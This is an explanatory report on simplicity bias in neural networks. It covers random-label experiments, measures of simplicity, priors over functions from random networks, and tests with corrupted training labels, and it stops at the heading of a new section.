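# Simplicity bias in neural networks and whether it survives corrupted training data

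## What simplicity bias is and how corrupted data tests it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler functions than others that would fit the training data equally well. Researchers use it to explain why very large networks, which could fit their data in countless ways, usually learn a function that also works on new cases. They also blame it when a network relies on a simple cue, such as the water behind a bird, and ignores the bird. Researchers can test how robust the bias is by deliberately corrupting the training data and examining what function the network learns.

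A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, passes it through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and produces a score for each possible class, such as cat, dog or truck. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Training requires a set of labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the label, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice, each step uses only a small random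 batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the network's answer matches the label. Test accuracy is the same share on examples not used in training. A network that scores high on both generalises, meaning it has at least roughly recovered the function that produced the correct labels, called the rule. A network can instead memorise, fitting individual training examples in a way that doesn't help it predict new ones. For training sets that contain errors, this report uses clean test accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen examples with correct labels and unaltered inputs.

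A network is overparameterised when it has enough weights to fit every training label, including wrong ones. Most experiments on this subject use overparameterised image classifiers. Large language models often aren't overparameterised, because they are trained on so much text.

### The random-label experiment

An old rule in statistics says that a model with more parameters than data points will fit the noise and fail on new cases. Neural networks had been exceptions to this rule for some time before anyone tested it in a clean experiment. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the worry to the 1990s and credits a single later paper with sharpening it.

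In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with one chosen at random. A picture of a frog might now be labeled a truck, and it kept that label throughout training. No rule connected the images to their new labels. The team then trained ordinary networks on this data with the same settings they used for the real labels.

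It did neither. The networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that slide pattern detectors across the image, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers. One MLP had one hidden layer and the other had three, with 512 units in each layer. The figures below are percentages from runs that used none of the usual methods for reducing overfitting.

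| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On the real labels all four reached 100% training accuracy. So the same Inception network, trained in the same way, gets a perfect training score on both sets of labels, and then classifies 86% of new images correctly in one case and 10%, which is pure chance, in the other. Fitting the nonsense took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, and the team hadn't tuned anything for the purpose.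 They also replaced the images themselves with random pixels, and the networks fitted those too, faster than they had fitted random labels on real images. (The guess in the paper is that random pixel patterns lie further apart than two photographs of cats do, so that it is easier to give them different labels.)

Zhang and colleagues then ran a graded version of the experiment, in which each label had a fixed probability of being redrawn at random. Most label-noise experiments since then derive from this design. At every level of corruption, the networks fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels. Test error rose steadily with corruption and reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only as the corruption became total. The networks had evidently learned the remaining signal and memorized the rest.

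These results are unsurprising given how many weights the networks have. The single-layer MLP has about 24 weights per training image, AlexNet 28 and Inception 33, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in conference slides with the same title as the paper, add a Wide ResNet with 179. The paper also proves that, for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels. The construction uses d weights to project every input onto a line, so that the n examples become n separate points. Just before each point it places a hinge, a unit that outputs zero up to its threshold and rises in a straight line after it. The slope of the leftmost hinge sets the output at the leftmost point. The next hinge has no effect there, so its slope can be chosen to correct the output at the second point, and so on along the line, with n thresholds and n slopes in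 all. For 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the total is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest of the four networks.

### Why capacity cannot explain generalisation

The classical explanation of generalisation relies on capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the reasoning in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the class has low capacity, then with enough data the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once. A low training error is then good evidence of a low true error, whichever function training picks, because such an inflexible class is very unlikely to fit the data well by chance.

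The first step fails for networks that can fit random labels. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure, describes how well the best function in the class can match labels assigned by coin flips, with 1 meaning a perfect match every time. For a network that fits random labels perfectly, this value is about 1, so the resulting bound guarantees only that the error will not exceed 100%.

The experiment also rules out low effective capacity as an explanation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. Effective capacity would be low if gradient descent could reach only a small part of the huge class of functions that a network's weights can express. But gradient descent itself found the functions that fit the random labels. A related idea, uniform stability, measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes. It fails for a different reason, which is that its definition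 ignores the labels, so it is the same for the run that generalises and the run that doesn't.

Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation are meant to reduce overfitting. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds cropped or recoloured copies of the images. Random cropping and weight decay raise Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%, and on ImageNet all three methods together raise test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. But ImageNet has a thousand classes, so even 59.80% is about six hundred times better than chance. Training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels also still reached 91.18% with dropout and weight decay. AlexNet with weight decay did fail to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, but it is hard to base a general account on one result.

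With noisy data, simple arithmetic is enough to show that the classical argument fails. Suppose that a share ρ of all labels is wrong at random, both in the training set and outside it. Even someone who knows the rule will then disagree with a share ρ of new labels. A network that fits its training set perfectly has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its true error is at least ρ, however much data it is trained on, and no theorem can guarantee a smaller gap.

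Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this didn't call for new theory because a flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones was already enough to explain it. His smallest example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can fit pure noise, but given points on a straight line it returns the line, since the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. He also shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, fits the partly altered CIFAR-10 labels without error and gets gradually worse on the test set as more labels change, just as the networks do.

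Wilson's formal argument uses a bound that most textbooks contain. Give every function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of h then exceeds its training error by at most

√( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ).

If the prior halves with each extra bit in the description of h, then ln 1/P(h) is the number of bits times 0.69, and short descriptions give tight guarantees. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes carry 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them can't have a shorter description than that. The square root then comes to about 1.07, so the bound permits any error rate. A network that fits the real labels may have a far shorter description, so the bound can distinguish the two cases, which Rademacher complexity could not. To guarantee a gap of ten points on CIFAR-10 with 95% confidence,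 the description can be at most about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. Refined bounds of the same family do better, and Wilson cites one by Lotfi and colleagues that caps the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are unpersuaded by appeals to the simplicity of a single function. They argue that classical theorems concern the simplicity of classes, and that for individual functions the word "simplicity" takes the place of a theorem. The dispute seems smaller given what the bound relies on. It holds for any prior fixed in advance, so a prior that gave ugly functions short descriptions would give equally valid guarantees for them. The bound is useful for real networks because training on real images ends at functions that are short in a natural code, a fact about training and images that takes experiments to establish.

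### What "simple" means

Experiments on simplicity bias need a way to measure simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews half a dozen definitions and concludes that there is no consensus. Five of them matter for what follows.

The most visual definition of simplicity counts the linear pieces in a decision boundary, the surface in input space where a network's answer changes from one class to another. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) rates a cue by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the cue allows. One cut is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, while five alternating bands of the two classes along the line require four. The definition is exact but very hard to apply to data that isn't synthetic.

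Another measure is sensitivity, for functions that take a string of bits and return one bit. It is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, write it as

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ),

where x is a random string and the sum runs over its positions. Three bits are enough to see how it behaves. Take the function that copies the first bit. Flipping that bit always changes the output and flipping the others never does, so the sensitivity is 1. Now take the majority function, which returns 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. On 000 and 111 no single flip matters. On each of the other six strings, two of the three flips tip the balance. That makes 12 effective flips over 8 strings, and a sensitivity of 1.5. Last, take parity, which returns 1 when the number of ones is odd. Every flip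 changes it on every string, so its sensitivity is 3, the most that three bits allow. The number has a practical meaning too. If each bit of the input flips with probability 5%, the output changes with a probability of at most 5% times the sensitivity: 5% for copying, 7.5% for majority, 15% for parity.

Frequency comes from signal processing. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and on this view a simple function consists mostly of slow waves, so its output changes gradually as the input changes. For bit strings, the waves are parities over groups of bits, and larger groups have higher frequencies. Copying a bit is a single wave of size one. Majority on three bits has three quarters of its squared weight on waves of size one and one quarter on the parity of all three bits, so its average wave size is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. For functions of bits, the average wave size always equals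 the sensitivity, which is also 1.5 for majority on three bits.

A function can also be simple because it depends on only a small part of its input. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias as dependence on a few directions in the input space. The test combines two images, keeping the part of the first that lies along those directions and taking everything else from the second. If the network's output stays the same as for the first image, it doesn't depend on the rest of that image. For this to count as a bias, a separate network trained only on the rest must also reach high accuracy, which shows that the rest contained usable information the original network did not use.

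The last of the five is description length, the number of bits needed to write a function down. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, which nobody can calculate in general but which a compressed file bounds from above. For imperfect data the more useful notion is the two-part code. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever the receiver still needs to get every label right:

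total bits = L(h) + Σ −log₂ h(y | x).

Here L(h) is the length of the model and h(y | x) is the probability it gives to the recorded label. The sum is the ordinary training loss, measured in bits. Simplicity bias here means preferring a longer model only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description. The saving grows with the number of examples but the added length does not, so the best model depends on the amount of data. A model that is 1,000 bits longer and saves a tenth of a bit per example breaks even at 10,000 examples and is preferred beyond that.

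These measures often agree, though they disagree on parity. Paren suspects that they are highly correlated outside carefully constructed functions, since each is related to how much information it takes to describe the function.

| Function of three bits | Straight cuts that suffice | Sensitivity | Input directions it depends on | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | very short |
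| Majority | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | short |
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 1 | short |

A short program can compute parity by adding up the bits and reporting whether the total is odd, and it stays just as short for a thousand bits. Parity also depends on the bits only through their sum, which is one direction. But it has the highest possible sensitivity and the highest possible frequency, so anyone who claims that training favours simple functions has to say whether parity counts as one. Gradient descent is known to struggle with parity over many bits, which is why Paren uses it as the hard function in his experiments. This suggests that sensitivity or frequency is a better guide than program length to what networks learn easily.

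Another weakness of description length is that it depends on the language used. A function that is short in one encoding may be long in another, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that there is no encoding-independent fact about which functions are simple. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem either. They mention the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has only one adjustable parameter but can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points by oscillating fast enough.

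One early measure of simplicity, the norm of a model's weights, did not track test error even on uncorrupted data. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, SGD starting from zero picks the fitting solution with the smallest norm, which is roughly the one with the smallest weights. But when they preprocessed the MNIST images of handwritten digits with a wavelet filter, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell by half. "Simple" can refer to different quantities, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

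### What corruption adds to the test

On clean data, a preference for simplicity doesn't raise the training loss, because the simple rule and countless more complicated functions all fit every label. If training ends at the rule, something other than the loss must have favored it. That preference could be strong or weak, since even a weak one can decide between functions with the same loss.

Corrupted labels let a complex function fit the training data better than a simple one. Suppose that 18% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random. A network that applies the correct rule gets 82% training accuracy. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, its loss is about 1.25 bits per label, while a network that memorises the errors can bring its loss close to zero. Gradient descent reduces the loss, so it keeps pushing the network to go beyond the rule and memorise the errors. If simplicity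 bias still affects what the network learns under these conditions, it does more than choose between functions that fit the data equally well.

The two-part code helps show what such a mark could look like. Sending 50,000 labels without any model takes 166,000 bits. With the rule in hand and 18% of the labels wrong, the corrections take about 62,500 bits. The shortest description therefore still includes the rule if the rule takes fewer than about 103,500 bits to write down. A network that fits every label has to store the corrections in its weights. It uses the fewest bits if it keeps the rule and adds a list of exceptions, and the most if it stores each label separately with no rule. Both solutions score 100% on the training set, so experimenters look at the course of training, the inside of the network and its answers to new inputs.

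Simplicity bias can "survive" corrupted data in three senses. The network may learn the simple rule first, so that its accuracy on clean test data rises early in training, before it has fitted the wrong labels, whether or not that accuracy lasts. The final network may contain the rule, so that the correct classes can be recovered from its inner layers. Or the network may use the rule to make predictions on clean new inputs, which is what a user would care about.

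A network can encode the rule behind the correct labels without following it in its outputs. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly random labels until most had fitted nearly all of them, and accuracy on clean test data fell sharply. A simple classifier that used the inner layers of the same networks did much better on the same test images in almost every case. Learning order is a separate issue. A network may generalize well partway through training and then get worse, so a paper that reports only peak test accuracy will make the bias look more robust than one that reports final accuracy.

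A useful benchmark for predictions on new inputs is a network that copies the label of the most similar training image. Even if that image always belongs to the right class, its label is wrong with probability ρ, so the copying network is right at most 1 − ρ of the time. A network with clean test accuracy above 1 − ρ is therefore more accurate than its own training labels, which is possible only by combining evidence from many examples. Accuracy below 1 − ρ is harder to interpret because the task may simply be difficult. For example, the one-layer MLP got half the test images wrong even when trained on correct labels.

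### Kinds of corruption, and how papers count it

Random wrong labels are the most common kind of corruption. The experimenter picks a share of the training examples at random and replaces their labels with wrong ones. The errors have no pattern, so no short function can predict them, and a network can fit them only by memorizing each one. When every wrong class is equally likely, researchers call the noise symmetric.

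Input noise corrupts the inputs a network receives but leaves the labels correct. Peters and colleagues compute each label from the original string, then flip bits in the string at random. Input noise affects learning differently from label noise, because the function that best predicts the label from a corrupted input can differ from the rule that produced the label. A network may therefore learn the best predictor for its training data and still not learn the original rule.

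Errors can also be coherent, meaning that one consistent false rule produces them, as when an annotator labels every wolf in snow a husky. In the two-part code, nine thousand random errors in CIFAR-10 each need a correction, whereas nine thousand coherent errors may need only one extra rule. A simplicity bias that resists random errors should therefore resist coherent ones much less. True exceptions also break the general pattern, but their labels are correct, as with "went" for the past tense of "go". A network should learn these exceptions, but nothing in the training set distinguishes them from errors.

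The remaining kind of corruption leaves the correct rule intact and weakens a rival to it. Many data sets contain a simple cue and a more complicated one that both predict the label. The experimenter lowers the predictivity of the simple cue, meaning the share of training examples on which it agrees with the label. Shah and colleagues did this by scattering a tenth of the points of a one-cut cue at random around the boundary, which limited that cue to 95% accuracy, while the banded cues beside it still allowed 100%. Relying on the complicated cue then gives a lower loss, and the experimenter can check whether the network learns to do so. Availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use a cue, still favours the simple one.

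Comparing results on label noise across papers takes some care, because "40% noise" has two meanings. Some experimenters choose 40% of the examples and draw a new label for each from all the classes, the true one included. Zhang and colleagues did it this way. With K classes, a redrawn label comes out correct by luck one time in K, so if q is the share of labels that the experimenter redraws, the share that ends up wrong is

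ρ = q − q/K.

Ketha and Ramaswamy report that with ten classes, redrawing 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the labels makes 18, 36, 54, 72 or 90% of all labels wrong, respectively. Other experimenters exclude the true class from the draw, so the percentage they report is ρ itself. The gap between the redrawn and wrong fractions is largest with two classes, where redrawing every label makes only half of them wrong.

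The difference matters most when ρ is high. With ten classes, the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one as long as ρ is below 90%, so the labels still carry some information about an image's class even when four in five of them are wrong. At exactly 90%, they carry none and are the pure noise of the original experiment. Only the convention that excludes the true class can go beyond 90%, where the labels become informative again. If every label is wrong, each one rules out a class, and a network that picked up on this would score below chance on clean test images.

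## Why random networks already favour simple functions

One explanation of simplicity bias is that it exists before training. The function computed by a network with random weights is far more likely to be simple than one picked uniformly at random from all the functions the network could compute. Training then only has to rule out functions that don't fit the data. On this account, the bias comes from the architecture, and gradient descent is mainly a fast way of finding weights that fit.

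The central quantity is the prior over functions, P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. The architecture and the distribution of the starting weights determine this prior, so researchers can measure it, whereas in the bound that Wilson uses, a theorist can choose any prior.

### Drawing networks at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured the prior for functions of seven bits. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, and they checked that it could express almost all of these functions.

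The experimenters drew every weight at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs, and recorded its answers in a fixed order. This gave a string of 128 zeros and ones that identifies the function. They repeated this with new weights and tallied how often each string appeared. The largest run made ten billion draws. To measure complexity, they used a Lempel-Ziv count, which goes through the string from left to right and counts the patterns that haven't occurred earlier, so a repetitive string gets a low count. Finally, they plotted each function's frequency against its complexity.

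If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies followed Zipf's law, which also describes word counts in books. The function in place r on the list has a probability of about

P = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) = 1 / (88.7 r),

so the most common function alone takes up about 1.1% of all draws. Over the whole list of functions the formula implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't register anything rarer than one in ten billion, and the measured part therefore covers about eight orders.

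All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The pattern also appeared when the team measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function or by measures related to sensitivity, and changing the distribution of the weights had little effect. The team also tested a more realistic case, a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They measured the complexity of a labelling as the share of images that have a close neighbour in input space with a different label. Less complex labellings were again more probable.

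### What the bound leaves open

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have. The bound also applies to many other processes that turn random inputs into outputs, such as RNA folding, provided the process is simple to describe and many inputs lead to the same output.

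Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument proves only that any bias will take this form, not that a network is biased. It also doesn't supply the values of a and b, although a determines how strong the bias can be. The bound is only an upper limit. Randomly drawn functions usually lie close to it, but a particular simple function can lie far below. For example, parity has a short program, so the bound allows random networks to compute it often but doesn't guarantee that they do.

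### From the prior to a prediction about training

Bayes' rule connects the prior to training. Given a training set S, the probability of a function becomes

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

P(S | f) is the likelihood, which measures how well f fits the labels. P(S) is the total probability of the labels over all functions and only rescales the result. The networks in this section's experiments are trained until they fit every label, so the likelihood is 1 for a function that reproduces all the labels and 0 for any other. The relative probabilities of the functions that fit therefore depend only on the prior.

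This strict likelihood has a drastic effect when some labels are wrong, as a toy case with the seven-bit strings shows. Suppose that the rule copies the first bit, that the training set contains 64 of the 128 strings, and that six of its labels are wrong. The two candidates are the rule itself and a patched version that copies the first bit except on the six mislabelled strings. Naming one of 128 strings takes 7 bits, so the six patches add about 42 bits to the description. If the prior halves with each added bit, the patched version starts out 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, times less probable than the rule.

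Under the strict likelihood, the patched version wins despite its lower prior, because the rule gets six labels wrong and its probability drops to zero. Suppose instead that each label is wrong with probability ρ. The likelihood of the rule is then (1 − ρ)⁵⁸ × ρ⁶, and that of the patched version is (1 − ρ)⁶⁴. At ρ = 10%, the patched version fits better by a factor of 9⁶, or about 531,000, but the rule's prior is so much higher that the rule is still about eight million times more probable.

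The winner changes where (1 − ρ)/ρ equals 2⁷, which is at ρ = 1/129, or just under 0.8%. If the learner assumes fewer errors than that, it is worth memorising each wrong label. The number of wrong labels makes no difference to this threshold, since each one adds 7 bits of description and brings the same gain in fit. (The two candidates also agree on all 64 unseen strings, so memorising costs no test accuracy here. In a real network the patches might spill over to neighbouring inputs.)

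### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Drawing random weights until one set fits the data would take far too long, so people train networks with gradient descent instead. The prior can therefore explain real networks only if gradient descent arrives at the same functions as random drawing would.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this with the MNIST digits, which they divided into odd and even. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it classified them all correctly, and recorded its answers to 100 test images. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights and counted how often each pattern of 100 answers came up. They used a Gaussian process for the random drawing. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the outputs of a random network follow a joint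 Gaussian distribution that the architecture determines, so one can sample functions that fit the training data without drawing any weights.

About 10³⁰ patterns of answers are possible, and the team thought the network could produce any of them and still fit the training set. Yet the same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the results under both SGD and random sampling. A pattern's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was slightly higher for SGD (1.88%) than for random sampling (1.61%). Only about one possible pattern in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer, which shows how strongly the prior affects the results.

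Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Batch size and optimiser shifted the probabilities somewhat, but they regard these as second-order effects and conclude that SGD isn't the main source of the bias. Their evidence covers only two-class tasks with small test sets. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide layers, and it can't adapt its features to the task, whereas the inner layers of a finite network can.

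### Weakening the bias on purpose

A match between the prior and the results of training doesn't prove that the prior causes good generalisation, since some other property of the network could be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, therefore varied the strength of the bias and measured the effect on test error. The bias is hard to change in networks of hinge units, because their prior barely depends on the scale of the starting weights. But networks of tanh units, which respond along a smooth S-shaped curve, enter a chaotic regime when the starting weights are large enough. In this regime, tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the networks' preference for simple functions weakens.

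The team trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings and tested them on the other 64, comparing initial weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8. On simple target functions, the network with a standard deviation of 8, which has the weaker simplicity bias, made far more errors. It typically settled on functions more complex than the target, while the other network typically settled on simpler ones. A third learner, which picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training strings, did no better than chance. On very complex targets, all three did badly. This is unavoidable because, by the "no free lunch" theorems, all learners perform equally badly when averaged over every possible target.

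Even in the chaotic network, where the bias was weaker, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found this nearly flat distribution at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level would grow as 2^(0.2K). Functions 100 bits more complex would then be about a million times as likely in total, although each one would still be extremely rare.

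With the flat distribution, the choice of function depends on the training data. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits them all about once in 850 times. The team multiplied this probability by the measured prior at each level of complexity. The result predicted well the complexity of the functions that training found, for both the strong and the weak bias. This makes it less likely that the larger weights did harm merely by making the network harder to train.

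Another experiment limited capacity directly by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. Error was lowest when this cap equalled the target's complexity. Raising the cap further made the random learner steadily worse but had little effect on the strongly biased network, which rarely produced the more complex solutions that the higher cap allowed.

### Other activations and architectures

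If the architecture produces the bias, a different architecture should be able to weaken or reverse it. Teney and colleagues make this case in two papers. According to Paren, *Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes that the bias depends on components such as the activation function, residual connections (which let a layer's input bypass the layer) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network). In *Do we always need the simplicity bias?* (2025), the team designed activation functions that make networks prefer complex functions. So a network with many weights doesn't have to prefer simple functions. The preference seems to depend on design choices that became common, perhaps because they work well on the data people care about.

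Paren trained MLPs and Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, to learn parities from partly noisy data. The Transformers overfitted less than the MLPs and coped better with noise, but they struggled with complex parities even when these predicted the label perfectly. The MLPs kept improving on complex parities with more data. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in Transformers. It is hard to credit the architecture alone, though, because at the same width setting the Transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP, and only the Transformer used dropout and weight decay.

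### Tests with corrupted labels

Valle Pérez and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of three collections, merged the classes into two groups, and corrupted the training labels to varying degrees. They then trained networks until they fitted every label. Test error rose with the level of corruption, as in the graded experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The team also estimated P(S), the probability that a random network produces all the training labels, and found that it fell by many orders of magnitude as corruption increased. Random networks are thus far more likely to produce the real labels than corrupted ones.

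From P(S) they calculated a limit on the expected test error ε of a learner that draws fitting functions according to the prior:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln 2m/δ) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of training examples and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit rose along with the measured error. For uncorrupted MNIST and a convolutional network it was 13.4%, against a measured error of 2.3%. Solving the formula for P(S) gives roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which sounds hopeless until one compares it with 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, the average over all ways of labelling 10,000 images with two classes. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 48.5% and the measured error 32.0%, which puts P(S) at around 10⁻²⁸⁸⁰. The prior favours the true CIFAR-10 labels too, but much less, and the guarantee is hardly better than a coin toss.

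The other test is in the preprint of the tanh study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). The team trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images with 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted, again until the networks fitted every label. With clean labels, the networks with the stronger bias made significantly fewer test errors, and their lead shrank as corruption increased. The team suggests that corrupted labels make the target more complex, so a preference for simple functions helps less. This fits the results on seven-bit functions, but the comparison is only qualitative because the team couldn't calculate the likelihoods for a problem of this size.

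In both tests the networks had to reproduce every wrong label, so the functions they learned could not be the rule itself, as in the strict version of the toy case. The results show that corruption makes the labels less probable under the prior and reduces the benefit of a strong bias, but they don't show how much of the rule remains in the learned functions.

### The volume hypothesis

The closely related volume hypothesis holds that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that don't, and that SGD usually finds one of them for that reason alone. Chiang and colleagues proposed it in 2022. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later tests that gave opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted its training set, and the resulting networks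 generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from molecular simulation and found that, in many of their models, typical networks that fit the data generalised at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD.

Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues far more, so Pakman and colleagues set out to cover the range in between. They used 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights. Each weight was either +1 or −1, so the number of possible weight settings was finite and volume could be measured by counting them.

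Randomly drawn weights would almost never fit 600 images in ten classes, so the researchers used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It keeps a running estimate, g, of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step, it proposes flipping a few weights and accepts the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), which steers the search towards combinations that few settings share. After every step, it raises the estimate for the current combination. Once the search visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts, and the algorithm continues with smaller adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours. Among the settings that fit every training image, the counts peak sharply at one test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from those settings would almost certainly have that accuracy.

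The table gives test accuracy in percent for the smallest of the three networks. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at each step, unlike SGD.

| Data set | Training images | Random fitting weights | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
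| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would explain why the earlier tests disagreed. The advantage shrank in all twelve comparisons (three networks, two data sets, two ways of training) from 30 to 300 images. It shrank in eight and grew slightly in four from 300 to 600. Gradient training was still ahead in every comparison at 600 images, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The whole-set version of gradient training did at least as well as SGD in most cases, so the randomness of small batches can't be the main reason for the advantage.

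The conclusion also depends on how you measure gradient descent's advantage. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gaps in percentage points tend to narrow as every method improves. The advantage grew on MNIST when measured by the ratio of test errors. The smallest network with random weights that fit the training data made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, which is consistent with the paper's interpretation.

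The size of the training set probably isn't the only reason these results look so different from those of the 2020 study, in which random sampling matched SGD. That study included a radar data set with just 301 training examples, where the test error was 5.4% for random sampling and 4.6% for gradient training. The number of classes could also matter, since the radar task had two and the task of Pakman and colleagues had ten. So could the networks, since the sampling assumed infinitely wide layers, while Pakman and colleagues limited the weights to two values.

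Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume isn't a fundamental explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises depends on data outside the training set, so saying that good solutions fill most of the space nearly restates what needs explaining. The prior over functions avoids this problem. If a random network computes the target with probability p, drawing networks until one fits the training data takes at most about 1/p attempts on average. The learner behaves as if it were choosing from only 1/p functions, and the number of examples it needs grows with ln 1/p. For p = one in a million, about 170 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. On this view, good solutions fill much of the space because the target is simple. Gradient descent still beat random drawing in all their comparisons, so at least in small networks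 with little data, the way training moves through the weights adds a bias that the prior doesn't account for.

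## Why gradient descent learns simple functions first

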